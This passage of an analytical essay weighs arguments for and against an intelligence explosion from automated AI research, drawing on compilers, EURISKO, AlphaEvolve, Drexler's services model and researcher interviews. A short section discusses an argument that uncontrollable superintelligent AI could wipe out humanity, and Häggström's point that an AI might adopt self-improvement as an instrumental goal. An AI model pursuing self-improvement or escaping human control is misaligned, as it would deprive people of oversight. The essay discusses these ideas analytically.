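None of the four premises requires the system to choose its own goals. They don't require a single system either, and Eric Drexler has proposed an alternative in which many specialised AI services share the work. So an AI that does what people ask could in principle satisfy all four, as long as people ask for the right tasks.

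### Whether the growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He argues against the hypothesis that AI will then become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it surpasses people by orders of magnitude. He considers the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that would need extraordinary evidence.

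Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad accepts that AI researchers may handle a large body of knowledge better than people do, but replacing human researchers would not replenish the supply of easy ideas.

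A formula that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows how much depends on this. Bostrom divides the design effort that goes into improving a system by its "recalcitrance", which is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose that the system does all the design work, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. What follows depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes:

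| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Proportional to I² | Reaches infinity at a finite date |
| Stays constant | Proportional to I | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |

Bostrom assumed the first of these in one of his models. His evidence was that computer hardware had improved very fast under what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's evidence, but it does not show that the third row describes AI research, where software may improve in a different pattern from chips.

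Thorstad finds the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis equally weak. Chalmers had pointed out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Similarly, an AI model could improve greatly on intelligence tests without becoming any better at designing models.

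He also argues that more computing power adds surprisingly little intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance. This argument is weaker than it looks, at least for the games. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every additional 400 points means ten times better odds against the same opponent, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers himself makes the general point that an argument which works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a logarithmic version of that scale. To assess the case for an intelligence explosion, it would be more useful to know how much faster research goes when the system improves.

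Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad applies this both to computer programs and to the mines, factories and power plants needed to make new hardware. This challenges the premise that the automated tasks determine how fast the process runs. They may well have done so at the beginning, when they took up most of the time, but once they are fast, the speed depends on the remaining tenth.

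Defenders can answer that an explosion need not stop when ideas get harder to find, if the ability to find them grows faster than the difficulty. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 survey of the case for an explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon emphasise that software can be copied. Once a laboratory has one good automated researcher, it can have as many as its computers can run. Drug companies could not copy their scientists, so we can't infer from their record what would happen if they could. Copying helps most when researchers are scarce, and does little for a laboratory that is short of computing power for experiments.

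Chalmers instead argues that the proportionality thesis needs to hold only for some class of systems that people can build, and only over a limited range. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against growth over many orders of magnitude. If an explosion means only that years of AI progress arrive within months, far fewer rounds of improvement might be enough, and much of his case would not apply.

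He is still right that early success is poor evidence of how long a process will last. In 1960, a well-known model of world population extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time to an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, if an AI system had sped up its own improvement for three rounds, people would know that the process could accelerate but not where it would stop.

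### Whether intelligence can grow on its own

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a more basic objection. He argues that intelligence always depends on its surroundings, including a body, a culture and a particular set of problems, so a better brain in the same surroundings may achieve little more than the old one. Thorstad cites Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which reflects this view. It measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a specified range of tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. A system's level of intelligence is therefore defined only relative to those tasks.

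If Chollet is right, step 1 of Good's argument is doubtful, because "every intellectual activity" isn't a single ability that a designer can keep increasing. The claim that each gain leads to the next also has a problem. Human researchers owe much of their success to instruments, colleagues and the accumulated work of others. An AI doing research would likewise depend on chips, data and experimental results, which do not improve just because the model does.

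Chalmers's 2012 reply addresses very similar objections from other critics. If a body or a culture is essential to intelligence, he says, designers can give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a whole environment, though that would take more computing power. His other version of the argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, so it does not depend on there being such a thing as general intelligence. The relevant range of tasks could be limited to AI research.

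This is a good answer to the claim that a machine cannot be intelligent without a body or a culture, but it is less convincing about speed. A laboratory can give its automated researchers access to experiments, but a three-month training run will still take three months unless they find a way to shorten it. Chollet's objection is therefore strongest against arguments that treat the system's intelligence as the only limit on progress.

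### Pursuing a goal without questioning it

One might still suspect that a machine that only pursues the goals people give it lacks the kind of intelligence an explosion requires. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective ways of reaching a given goal. General intelligence is the broader human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

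Müller and Cannon criticize a standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think these premises cannot be combined, because the first needs general intelligence and the second only instrumental intelligence. They are not arguing about how fast AI could improve. But if superintelligence required the ability to question goals, a system that only pursued the goals it was given could never become superintelligent, however good it became at carrying out tasks.

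The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. An agent that never questions its final goal still has to think hard about its instrumental goals, and Häggström considers this a hallmark of intelligence. Self-improvement could be one such instrumental goal, since a more capable system is more likely to achieve almost any final goal.

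Häggström is also writing about danger, but his distinction fits AI research well. A system asked for a model that handles long documents better needs to work out how to find and fix the fault, but it doesn't need to consider whether long documents matter. The research judgement this takes lies in choosing instrumental goals, so a machine can have it without ever questioning an instruction.

Müller and Cannon raise another concern, which this reply does not answer. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess and Go better than any person, so in a sense they have a great deal of instrumental intelligence. But a chess program has no information about anything beyond its 64 squares, and Müller and Cannon ask how it could ever come to deal with anything else. Getting better at chess will not enable it to design a better chess program. For the same reason, a coding system could keep improving at the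 tasks in its tests without learning how to choose an experiment. To set off an explosion, its skill at reaching goals would have to extend to the work that produces its successor.

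## Why compilers and other self-applied tools stop improving

A compiler can work on itself, unlike a chess program, which cannot rewrite its own code by playing chess. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the instructions that a computer runs. An optimising compiler also makes the machine code faster without changing what it does. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own source code, and programmers have used compilers this way for decades.

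### How a compiler rebuilds itself

Suppose programmers have an old compiler and write the source code for a new one, which contains a better method of optimising programs. The rebuilding has three steps:

1. The old compiler translates the new source code. This produces a slow copy of the new compiler. The slow copy applies the better method to whatever it translates, but its own machine code came from the old compiler and is inefficient. It takes 100 seconds to translate the new source code.
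2. The slow copy translates the same source code. This produces a fast copy, whose own machine code now benefits from the better method. The fast copy takes 80 seconds to do the same job.
3. The fast copy translates the source code again. This produces another compiler that takes 80 seconds.

The last step gains nothing because the slow and fast copies follow the same method, so they produce the same machine code from the same source code. The fast copy only finishes sooner. Programmers use this to check for errors. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, goes through these three steps and compares the last two results. A difference usually means something has gone wrong.

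The compiler therefore cuts its running time by a fifth only once, because executing the same method faster does not change the method. The programmers changed it when they wrote the new source code, and the compiler will not get any faster until they think of another improvement.

In a 2008 blog debate with Hanson about how quickly an AI system might improve itself, Yudkowsky described a case in which a compiler could keep improving after its first rebuild. A compiler might have so many possible optimisations to search that it runs out of time and uses only the ones it has found. A faster copy would get further in the same time and might find something new. In his example, the first rebuild makes the compiler 20 per cent faster. The extra searching raises the total to 24 per cent and then 24.8, but it never passes 25 because each gain is a fifth of the one before.

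Yudkowsky calls this ratio k, the physicists' symbol for the average number of neutrons that each neutron sets off in an atomic pile like the one in Turing's comparison. The compiler's k is 0.2. According to Yudkowsky, k was 1.0006 in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. At that value, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

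### What Chiang and Yudkowsky conclude

Ted Chiang objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion in his New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he is arguing against the idea that programs could design better and better versions of themselves without end. A compiler can produce a better version of itself, but the improvement stops almost at once. Chiang takes this as a reason to doubt that an AI program would do any better.

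Yudkowsky agrees that a compiler applied to itself stops improving, but he attributes this to the work it leaves to people. A compiler has no information about what a program is for, so it cannot replace the program's method with a better one. His other two examples are meant to show the same weakness in tools that did more than a compiler.

One self-applied tool is EURISKO, a program developed around 1980 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of its heuristics suggested new ones, and these could change one another and even themselves. In this way EURISKO moved from investigating extreme cases to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat used it to design computer chips and fleets for a war game called Traveller, in which it became champion without having played against a person before.

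EURISKO could change its own method, which a compiler cannot do. But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped by removing bad heuristics. Yudkowsky argues that it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. EURISKO changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of everyday knowledge, and Hanson was more sympathetic than Yudkowsky to the theory behind it. If a shortage of knowledge was the problem, a modern language model, which has learned from a large part of the internet, might not stop where EURISKO did.

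EURISKO is shaky evidence for either explanation. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a forum post, complained that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results and asked whether the program might have been like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. Lenat pruned the heuristics as the program ran, so it is hard to know how much of its success was due to him.

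Yudkowsky's other example is Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. Engelbart wanted computers to make people better at thinking, including the people who design computers. Hanson asked why Engelbart had not taken over the world, if tools that improve tools can produce compounding gains.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. A word processor makes it easier to move paragraphs around, but the writer still has to come up with the argument. Suppose Engelbart expected a gain of 20 per cent because he overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The actual gain would be 2 per cent. His group also depended on the rest of the world for most of its technology. If it produced only 1 per cent of the advances it used, working 50 per cent faster would speed up its overall progress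 by half a per cent.

Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computers make an office worker only 10 per cent more productive, even at building better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the 10 per cent to be generous, and to cover only gains that go into making still better tools. A computer can be enormously useful for solving equations without adding much to those gains. The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he had no measurement of how much of the gain people could reinvest.

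Chiang and Yudkowsky mostly agree about what compilers do, but Chiang sees them as a reason to doubt that programs can keep improving themselves. Yudkowsky thinks compilers stop improving because people still do the inventing, and he expects a very different result from a machine that can invent. Compilers can't settle this because they can't invent, though they do refute the simple argument that a program able to improve itself must go on improving. Yudkowsky's explanation fits all three of his examples, but none of them shows that improvement would have continued if a machine had done the inventing. EURISKO, which came closest to inventing for itself, also stopped improving.

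### Computers that design computers

Chip design is a harder example for Yudkowsky, because computers have long done much of the work. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that Intel already improves itself in this way. Its engineers use computers to design the next generation of processors, and the faster processors let them run more detailed simulations and leave more of the work to design software, which helps them design faster processors again. But Intel has not set off an intelligence explosion. Naam points out that its growth slowed as the company got bigger, as happens at most large technology companies.

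How much the engineers' progress depends on their own chips is a better measure here than company growth, since sales can slow while the chips improve as fast as ever. In 2008, when the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every eighteen months, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change by only a month or so in either case. A reader who said he had worked at Intel disagreed. He thought computers from ten years ahead could make design cycles hundreds of times faster, because the engineers relied so heavily on simulation. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known this.

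If the reader was right, the loop was much stronger than Yudkowsky assumed, yet it still did not lead to runaway improvement. One likely reason is that designing a chip is only part of making a better one. The reader also noted that new manufacturing processes require many physical experiments, and that faster computers would not speed up much of that work.

Chan and colleagues accept that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. They argue that AI may be different because the machine does more of the work. Suppose a design takes 100 days, with computers calculating for 20 days and people working for the other 80. Doubling the computers' speed saves 10 days, and doubling it again saves 5. If the computers' part takes 80 days instead, the same two improvements save 40 days and then 20. The savings still shrink with each doubling, but they can add up to almost 80 days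 instead of almost 20.

The savings shrink like this unless the machines also take over the work people still do. Chan and colleagues expect AI to do this, so that each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research than the last. They estimate that once AI does all the research, even today's rate of efficiency improvements would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

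This is a good answer to Naam, whose example has people doing much of the design. But it depends on the machines' share of the work continuing to grow, and the history of chip design cannot show that it will. Vinding also argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy. More efficient software would ease these shortages by letting the same chips run more agents, though the agents would still need chips for their experiments.

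### Programs that search for better programs

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google introduced in 2025 and built on its Gemini models. Unlike a compiler, it can change how a program solves a problem as well as how fast the program runs. It writes many versions of a program, tests them automatically and develops the most successful ones further. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of the results that Google reported. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, a kernel being a small program that performs a heavily repeated calculation on a chip. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide.

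So Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training. But people had already picked out the problems AlphaEvolve worked on, and a computer could measure whether each new version was better. The effect on training as a whole is also much smaller than 23 per cent. If the kernel accounted for a twentieth of the training time, for example, the improvement would shorten training by slightly less than 1 per cent. Training a model faster also doesn't by itself make it better at finding the next improvement. Google would have to use the time it saved to train a more capable model.

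The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried something similar on a much smaller scale in March 2026, with a project called autoresearch. He gave an agent the code for training a small language model and let it run experiments of about five minutes each on a single chip. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by about 11 per cent.

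Fortune (2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, automated search that AI companies have used for years to find better model designs and settings. AutoML usually chooses its next experiment by random variation or an evolutionary procedure, whereas Karpathy's agent could read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to change. The difference is real because the agent isn't limited to ideas from a list somebody wrote for it.

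But the changes it found were modest. It adjusted some constants in the training procedure, added a scaling factor, and changed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A lucky seed may improve one result without improving the method. Karpathy said the changes were real and that he had missed them himself, but he did not consider them ground-breaking research.

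### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain this pattern with a simple model. They compare the possible improvements to a program with apples on a tree. A robot picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low ones, while a person is slower and can reach them all. The number of apples left depends on how much work each of them has done:

apples left = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

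Here λ is the share of apples within the AI agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first part of the formula covers the low apples, which both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only the human can reach.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach only the lowest 60. Each week the robot picks half of the low apples that remain. A person at an identical tree picks a tenth of all the remaining apples each week. The robot picks 30 apples in the first week and the person picks 10. By the fifth week the robot picks only about two, and it can never reach the 40 highest apples. The person's total passes the robot's in the ninth week.

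A second robot of the same height would barely help, because it could reach only the apples that the first one has nearly finished picking. Cunningham and Shetty therefore warn against adding up agents' gains. They estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied program about as much as a professional could in a week, or in about a month on a looser reading of the evidence, but running the same agent twice would not double that gain.

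The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model to a fixed level as quickly as possible, gives some support to this picture. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 successive records. AI systems are credited with helping on four of the recent improvements. One of these saved about 1.2 per cent by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and another saved about 0.9 per cent by combining two operations on the chip. By contrast, human researchers cut the time by 21 per cent with Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon.

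The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because Muon arrived in October 2024, when training still took about half an hour, and the AI systems joined after people had made many of the large improvements. But the AI systems also relied on standard programming techniques that work on many problems, whereas Muon came from original mathematical research. An agent's speedup can also look spectacular when nobody has optimised the program before. In one set of tests, an agent made a calculation 142 times faster mainly by replacing Python code with calls to a mathematical library.

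The easy gains probably run out sooner in some parts of AI development than in others. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because trying out an idea takes few resources. They expect less from agents in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of resources. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Such work could produce one of the growth spurts they describe.

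### Whether a taller robot can keep going

In the model so far, the robot's reach is fixed, just as the compiler's method is. But AI models can improve from one generation to the next, and a more capable agent may find improvements that its predecessor would have missed no matter how long it searched. Cunningham and Shetty therefore add a version in which the robot grows taller by eating the apples it picks.

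As with Turing's ideas that prompt further ideas, the harvest dies out if every 10 apples bring only 8 more within the robot's reach, and keeps growing if they bring 12. Which happens depends on how much each apple adds to the robot's height and how many apples hang just above its reach. For AI research to keep growing in the same way, each generation's discoveries would have to improve the next generation by more than the last improvement did. Cunningham and Shetty present this only as a proof of concept, and nobody knows how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents.

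Automated search can therefore avoid the compiler's limit if its discoveries make the next agent better at making discoveries. If they only make the same agent faster or cheaper, the search will still run out of improvements, though later than a compiler does. AlphaEvolve's kernel, taken by itself, is closer to the second case.

A laboratory could easily mistake agents that depend on human ideas for agents that can keep improving on their own. Cunningham and Shetty note that each human discovery also creates room for agents to make new ones, although their model leaves this out. After people invent a procedure such as Muon, an agent can tune its settings and speed up its code. An agent might therefore keep finding improvements for years only because people keep giving it new methods to work on. To test this, the laboratory would have to stop adding human ideas and see whether later generations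 of agents still found improvements that earlier ones could not.

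## Whether many automated tasks add up to automated research

An agent that can only tune and speed up methods such as the Muon optimizer depends on the people who invent them. But people can also break invention into smaller tasks, such as reading earlier results, proposing a change, writing the code and comparing the new method with the old one. If AI took over these tasks one at a time, it might eventually invent methods without human help.

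Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the strongest case that many automated tasks add up to automated research in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, he calls research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate".

### Drexler's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

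1. People develop AI by doing a range of research and engineering tasks.
2. Advances in AI will gradually automate or speed up all human tasks.
3. Therefore they will gradually automate or speed up all the tasks of AI development.
4. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them needs a system that is good at everything.
5. Therefore many specialised systems can together improve AI technology again and again, without any system that modifies itself.

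Steps 1 to 3 stay close to Drexler's own wording, while 4 and 5 condense a longer discussion.

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. One service might search for better network designs, while others write training algorithms, build tests or design chips. When the design search finds a better design, developers can use it in the next version of every service, including the design search itself. Drexler describes this process as "stable systems build stable systems", since no system rewrites itself.

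This avoids the compiler's limit, because other services can replace a service whose method is fixed with one that works differently. The collection can keep improving as long as something in it comes up with new methods.

Parts of this already exist. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of a frontier AI company used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made by himself. These environments are simulated tasks for future models to practise on. The tools contributed to later models even though they stayed the same.

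Drexler's argument requires much less than Good's single machine that is better than people at everything. He keeps the idea that AI could outperform people at developing AI, but he spreads that ability over many systems, none of which has to excel at anything else. He also rejects an assumption he finds common in later discussions of AI risk, that the system doing the designing must be the one that improves. He separates competence from learning, which usually go together in people. A finished AI system can be expert without learning anything more, because the learning happens in the process that produces its replacement.

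Drexler's argument depends mostly on step 2, which he introduces as a hypothesis. Anyone who accepts it has already accepted that AI will be able to choose research problems, since people do that too. The argument is therefore a good reason to think that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a single self-improving machine, but a weaker reason to think that systems that do well-defined tasks will go on to do the rest of research.

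Drexler acknowledged that in 2019 people still had to define the range of designs that an automated search could explore. He expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but he thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas. In the long run he expected people mainly to describe tasks and evaluate results, with AI progress per unit of human effort rising "without obvious bound". For example, if an advance takes one hour of human work instead of a hundred, progress per hour of human work has risen a hundredfold, even though people are still involved and the experiments behind the advance could take as long as before.

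### The work that is hard to hand over

Step 4 is also open to challenge. A researcher might think that a change to a model's memory will help it with long documents. She trains five small models with the change and five without it, then compares them. Three of the changed models do about 1 per cent better, one does no better and one does much worse. The gain could be luck, a bug could have caused the bad run, or the change might work only with certain settings.

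She can easily ask an AI system to calculate the average. Deciding what to do next is harder to delegate, because it depends on why she expected the change to work, what went wrong in last month's experiments and what else she could do with the chips. She would have to tell the system most of what she knows about the project. Deciding when to give up is harder still to delegate as a separate task, because one more experiment nearly always seems to need few resources, and the waste becomes obvious only after three months of experiments.

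Choosing a problem, designing an informative experiment, interpreting an ambiguous result and dropping a failing line of work depend heavily on one another. An experiment is informative only if its possible results would lead a researcher to do different things, and she can't judge that without knowing the other options. A system could therefore be excellent at each well-defined task and still combine them badly.

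Laboratories do divide this work among people. Owen notes that supervisors sometimes give someone else a project idea to carry out, which is one reason his interviewees disagreed about how formulaic the detailed planning of experiments is. But the person who takes over brings some judgement of their own, so handing over the work does not show that anyone can reduce it to instructions.

### What AI researchers expect

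All eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They named reliability, open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty among the things AI still had to master.

The participants disagreed about how far implementation would be automated. Two predicted that within five years, agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working code and experiments, which might automate half or more of the participants' own work. Two expected only a modest effect, and the other four were in between. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper limit.

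The optimists were much closer to right about coding, where progress came well ahead of schedule. Automation has even extended to some experiment design, as Anthropic's agents designed their own experiments in 2026, though people had set the problem.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, describe a larger set of interviews from August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen described a path on which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. One company researcher thought that a model really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development).

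Fifteen of the 25 participants separated having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought instead that AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

A PhD student explained why good research ideas might be so hard to automate. Most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which, and AI models tend to learn what is typical. The student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that would change the whole field, but expected AI to find ways of making pre-training significantly more efficient within a year or two. So only part of having ideas may be hard to automate, and AI progress might speed up a good deal before machines can do that part.

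Researchers' views differed most clearly by workplace. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student and imagined the process as an enormous search through every choice that affects a model.

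Each side had an explanation for the other's views. One company researcher said that people in the laboratories had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out false. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some company staff admitted that firm believers are more likely to join. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism.

These interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and through papers and workshops on related subjects, so their sample probably overrepresents people who take automated research seriously. The team also used Claude to help sort participants' positions on how clear the path was.

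### Why new evidence may not settle it

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held the closed-door workshop that Toner and colleagues describe. People from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society attended for a day and a half. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

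Toner and colleagues describe several ways automation could unfold. AI might take over more and more of the research, with each advance making the next one faster, or it might do so while the improvements dwindle. It might also automate coding and experiments but leave people with other work that limits the overall pace. In what the report calls the "expanding pie" model, people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

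The expanding pie is a serious problem for Drexler's argument because the list of tasks keeps growing. He could reply that AI will learn the new tasks too, and the thousand training environments give him some support. Building such environments for language models is fairly new work, and one employee was already leaving much of it to AI. But AI has to take over tasks faster than new ones appear, and nothing in his argument guarantees that it will.

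Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement in advance. When AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expected a plateau could see a limit to the models' intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. Successes are just as ambiguous. A growing share of automated tasks looks like acceleration to people who expect rapid progress, but those who expect a plateau can answer that AI has so far taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so faster progress only means it will stall sooner.

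They suggest tracking how fast AI advances through four kinds of work, from engineering to conducting experiments, then to proposing experiments and drawing conclusions, and finally to setting the direction of research. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two, where clear evidence of progress might appear only shortly before full automation. They also suggest recording whether human researchers keep taking on new kinds of task as AI takes over the old ones, which is directly relevant to the expanding pie.

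### Forecasts that put the coder first

Some forecasters model the gap between coding and research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project forecasting group, distinguishes a superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher. The coder can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, while the researcher can do the job of the best human AI researcher. The forecast gives each milestone its own multiplier for how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help than with people alone. The superhuman coder's multiplier is 5.

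The forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher on their own, through software advances alone. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. If not, their median estimate was four years, with an 80 per cent range from 1.5 to 10.

At five times the human pace, four years of work takes less than ten months. The range becomes roughly four months to two years, and it would be shorter if the AI kept getting faster during that time. This assumes that a system that is mainly good at coding speeds up the advances that lead to research judgement as much as it speeds up other algorithmic progress. If it only doubled the pace of those advances, the four-year gap would take two years to close.

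The AI Futures Project has changed its dates for automated coding several times. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it expected smaller speed-ups before then. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's date moved earlier by a similar amount. In its second-quarter update, the group said its timelines were slightly shorter again.

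An automated coder is also a different milestone from a superhuman coder. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It could reach that point while its engineers were still useful. The new dates are therefore weak evidence about the length of the gap between automated coding and automated research. Someone could accept mid-2028 for the automated coder and still expect automated research much later.

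Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, helps show how much a very large speed-up would depend on research judgement. In one of its examples, AI makes research 2,500 times faster by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment.

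Avoiding bugs is a coder's job and contributes only a factor of 2. Choosing experiments and learning from them both require research judgement and together contribute a factor of 50. The remaining factor of 25 could come from coding or research judgement, because an experiment's resource needs can be reduced by writing more efficient code or by thinking of a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Second Thoughts describes any one of these improvements as a remarkable achievement.

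### Whether AI research comes early or late

A forecast that superhuman coding will lead to automated research within a year or so implies that AI research will be among the first jobs AI takes over completely. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research will be automated late, because most of a researcher's job requires abilities besides reasoning, such as carrying a long project through, coordinating with colleagues and handling equipment. By the time AI can do all of that, it should be able to do most other jobs.

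The main example is the work of medical scientists. Epoch AI took 14 of their tasks from O\*NET and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. It then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 classify tasks in 12 common research occupations, and again much of the work required physical presence or complex computer use.

This is reasonable evidence about laboratory science but much weaker evidence about AI research. Medical scientists prepare tissue samples and handle toxic materials, whereas AI researchers can do most of their experiments on a computer. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, Epoch AI counted conferring with health departments as abstract reasoning, but not planning studies of disease. The point about long projects and coordination does apply to AI research, and it is similar to the difficulty faced by the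 researcher with five ambiguous results.

Epoch AI also notes that people have long automated parts of research, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, and that the benefits had been "rather marginal". METR's later estimate of how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic suggests that the benefits are no longer marginal, at least for AI research.

People who expect AI research to be automated early reply that AI companies pay their researchers so much that replacing them could be worthwhile even if the first capable systems were very expensive to run. One participant in Field and colleagues' interviews suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. They add that AI research faces less regulation than many other professions, and that the companies know their own models' strengths and have plenty of records of AI research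 to train on. Toner and colleagues think a company could conceivably automate its AI research fully and still lack the data to automate work in other industries.

Another reply is that research can succeed even if most ideas fail. A surgeon has to get nearly every operation right, but a laboratory can benefit from one excellent idea among a hundred bad ones. An AI system that is often wrong but sometimes brilliant could therefore be useful, provided that the laboratory can identify the excellent idea at a reasonable cost. Small experiments can eliminate many of the bad ideas, but they are less reliable for deciding which of the rest will still work in a full-sized model.

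People disagree about timing partly because they disagree about whether AI research requires general skills. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop thought it obvious that an AI system able to do AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Epoch AI also believes that research requires broad abilities, but concludes that AI will take over other jobs first. If the abilities arrive together, the order may depend largely on what companies choose to automate. But AI research could be automated well before most office work if it needs only a narrow set of skills that a company can train for.

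The early success of coding agents doesn't show which of these views is right. Epoch AI counts coding as abstract reasoning, so on its argument, machines could write nearly all of a laboratory's code years before they can do a researcher's whole job.

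## How the work left to humans limits the speed-up

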